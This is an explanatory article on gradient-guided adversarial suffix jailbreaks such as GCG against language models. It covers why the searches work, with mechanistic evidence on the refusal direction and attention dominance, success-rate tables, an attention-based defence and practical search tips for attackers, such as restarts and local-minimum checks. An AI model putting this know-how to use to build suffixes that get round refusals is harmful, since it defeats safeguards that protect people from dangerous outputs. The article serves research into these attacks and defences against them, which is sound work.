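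Counting shows why such control is plausible. Falcon has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are 65,536¹⁰ ten-token prompts, each with one most likely next token. On average, each token is the most likely next token for about 10⁴³ prompts. The prompts may be spread unevenly, though, and some tokens may not be the most likely next token for any of them.

The 54% of evenly drawn tokens that the search missed may be unreachable, or the search may have failed to find the right prompts, so Bhargava and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. They also prove an upper limit on how far added tokens can shift the output of a single self-attention unit, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. If the fixed text moves the unit's output too far from the desired value, k added tokens can't move it back, though the distance they can correct grows with k. The proof doesn't extend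 to a whole model.

The experiment didn't use safety-trained chat models, so it shows only indirectly how easily a suffix can produce an agreeable first word.

### A smooth function beneath the tokens

Unlike the code, a language model provides information about which symbol to try next, because developers train it by gradient descent, which requires the loss to change gradually as the model's internal numbers change. The loss also changes gradually as the token embeddings change, even though only certain embeddings correspond to real tokens.

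Suppose the search changes the embedding at position i by dᵢ. The change in loss is then approximately

Σᵢ ∇ᵢL · dᵢ + ½ Σᵢ dᵢᵀHᵢᵢdᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ dᵢᵀHᵢⱼdⱼ

The first sum uses the slope at each position, and GCG's estimate includes only this sum. The second adds the curvature at each position, and the third adds the interactions between pairs of positions (H is the table of second derivatives). For a single swap, every dᵢ except one is zero, so the interactions are zero and only one curvature term remains. The approximation also leaves out higher-order terms, and GCG uses its exact test to discard bad suggestions.

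A continuous method such as PEZ or GBDA eventually has to turn all its positions into real tokens. If it does this in one step for 20 positions, all 20 curvature terms and 190 pairwise interactions can affect the loss. If it has also reached a minimum between tokens, the slopes are zero and the curvature and interaction terms can't sum to a negative number, so to second order, rounding can't lower the loss. Swapping one token at a time avoids this problem because the search measures the loss after each change and can respond to it.

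This makes continuous methods harder to use but doesn't rule them out. When Cakar and colleagues divided a fixed number of iterations between Soft-GCG and GCG, giving more to Soft-GCG worked better, and finishing with GCG wasn't necessary. They had expected a continuous search to need some GCG steps at the end to repair the damage from rounding, but Soft-GCG's falling temperature had already removed most of the need for rounding. As in their other Soft-GCG tests, they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

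### What suffixes change inside a model

Successful suffixes may look as random as failed ones, but they affect the model's internals very differently. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison. Cakar and colleagues later used the paper's refusal direction as a search score.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model received 128 harmful requests in three versions: unchanged, with one optimised suffix, and with a freshly drawn random suffix of the same length. The experiment measured how closely the model's activations at the last token of the prompt aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment was high for the unchanged requests and those with random suffixes, but the optimised suffix reduced it sharply, to about the level of harmless requests. Adding tokens to the end of a prompt is therefore not enough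 by itself to weaken the refusal signal.

Eight attention heads contributed most to this signal. An attention head builds up information at one token by taking a weighted average over the tokens before it. The weights add up to one, so when one token gains weight, others lose it. These eight heads normally gave most of their weight to the harmful request. The optimised suffix drew much of that weight away, while random suffixes drew away much less. The experiment covers only one model and one optimised suffix, so it can't show how common this effect is.

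Ben-Tov and colleagues studied many more suffixes, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. They took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the attention that carries information from the suffix to the chat markers just before the answer. Almost all the attacks then failed. Blocking the suffix's other connections stopped only some of them. They also took 300 failed attacks and replaced the attention output at the same markers with output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of these then succeeded, even though their suffixes hadn't changed.

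To measure how strongly a suffix influences the last marker, they split the attention output there into the contributions of different parts of the prompt. If Y is the total output and Yₛ is the part from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

(Yₛ · Y) / ‖Y‖²

For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 75%, which leaves 25% for the rest of the prompt. GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, which included random characters or words, arbitrary facts, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. The influence of the harmful request shrank to almost nothing in the later layers.

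Suffixes with more dominance also worked on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer. The relationship held among failed attacks, so it wasn't just a by-product of success. Because dominance varies even among suffixes that lead to a refusal, it could be another source of partial credit. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues added a reward for attention on the suffix to GCG's usual score. Each search used a single request, and the table shows the average share of all test requests on which the resulting suffix worked.

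| Model | GCG | GCG with attention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

Weakening the strongest 1% of these attention contributions cut the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on general ability tests fell by about two percentage points or less. The attacks were made before this defence was in place, so a new search against the defended model might do better.

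The refusal direction can't be the whole explanation. Arditi and colleagues removed it from the models' weights and compared this attack with others on HarmBench requests, using each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Refusal direction removed | GCG, one suffix per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.2% | 79.5% |
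| Qwen-14B | 84.3% | 83.5% |

GCG beats complete removal of this direction on all three Llama models, which it shouldn't do if suffixes worked only by suppressing the direction. Without the system prompt, removing the direction from Llama-2-7B led to harmful answers 79.9% of the time. GCG suffixes may therefore also counteract the safety instructions in Llama's system prompt, perhaps by drawing attention away from them.

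More recent experiments support a causal role for the refusal direction in newer models. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested eight models, including one from the Qwen3.5 family. Text inserted at the end of a request made them refuse more often. Subtracting each model's refusal direction just before the answer began removed between 41% and 92% of that increase, while subtracting random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The experiments didn't test whether optimised suffixes suppress the refusal direction in these models.

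### Two other explanations

A search might succeed mainly because its starting prompt is already close to a solution and needs only a few lucky token swaps, rather than because it explores the space well. Hand-refined prompts had already jailbroken GPT-4o on most requests before any automatic search, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that starting GCG from a hand-written jailbreak gave it a strong head start. The resulting suffixes mostly improved on ordinary GCG's by about as much as those found with the attention reward.

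Alternatively, safety training may be so shallow that almost any search method guided by a useful score will succeed. Random and gradient-guided swaps performed almost equally well on Llama-2-7B, which fits this explanation. Bhargava and colleagues' finding that a few tokens can often change a model's most likely next word fits it too.

Neither explanation fits all the evidence. GCG can succeed when it starts from a row of exclamation marks, and on Llama-3-8B the hand-written prompt failed on every request until random search added a suffix. PEZ and GBDA also used the target loss but mostly failed, so a useful score isn't enough if the method can't use it to find good tokens.

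Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that suffixes do more than produce an agreeable opening. When they wrote that opening into the model's answer themselves, blocking attention from the suffix to the chat markers still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. Shallow safety training may make the first word easy to change, but the suffix often has to keep influencing the answer after that.

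An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the starting prompt and the selection rule independently. Half the runs would start from a hand-written prompt and half from neutral tokens. From each start, one group would draw random suffixes, another would run an ordinary search, and a control group would make the same kinds of swaps as the search but accept them at random, about as often as the search does. Every group would get the same number of evaluations and final answers.

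If the starting prompt accounts for most of the success, all the groups that have it should do well and those without it should do badly. If partial credit matters, the ordinary search should beat both the random suffixes and the control group from the same start. Repeating the experiment on a model with deeper safety training would test whether shallow training is the main reason for success. If it is, the search's advantage should mostly disappear on that model.

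Qi and colleagues' deeper training reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 but didn't eliminate it, so shallow training accounts for part of GCG's success. The remaining successes can't all be credited to the search, because there were no comparison groups that used random suffixes or random acceptance.

### Local minima

A search gets stuck at a local minimum when every one-token swap makes the loss worse even though a better suffix exists. Suppose two positions in the code earn one point for 3–3, two points for 7–7 and nothing for any other pair. From 3–3, changing either digit alone loses the point, so a random search that changes one digit at a time and keeps only improvements never leaves 3–3.

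GCG moves to the best candidate even if that candidate is worse than the current suffix. If GCG moves from 3–3 to 3–7, it can reach 7–7 on the next step. But if it moves to 3–5, the best available change leads back to 3–3. With ten symbols, 2 of the 18 possible changes lead towards the better pair. With 32,000 symbols, only 2 of 63,998 do, so GCG would spend a very long time moving away from 3–3 and back again.

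An attacker can escape 3–3 by changing both tokens at once, but only by finding the right pair among about a billion. Restarting from a different suffix is often more practical, since the new search may reach another working suffix without passing through 3–3. This may be one reason several short searches did better than one long one in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

Researchers rarely check whether a search has reached a local minimum. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective on both models studied, one from the Gemma family and one from the Llama family. The paper used ready-made suffixes instead. As with a flat success curve, the cause can't be identified from the failure alone.

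An attacker can check for a local minimum by testing random single-token swaps in the final suffix. If none of 5,000 swaps lowers the loss, probably fewer than 0.06% of all possible swaps would. That could still be almost 400 of the 640,000 available, so the search may only need more evaluations. Testing all 640,000 would show whether the suffix is a local minimum for single-token swaps, but would take more evaluations than the original GCG search.
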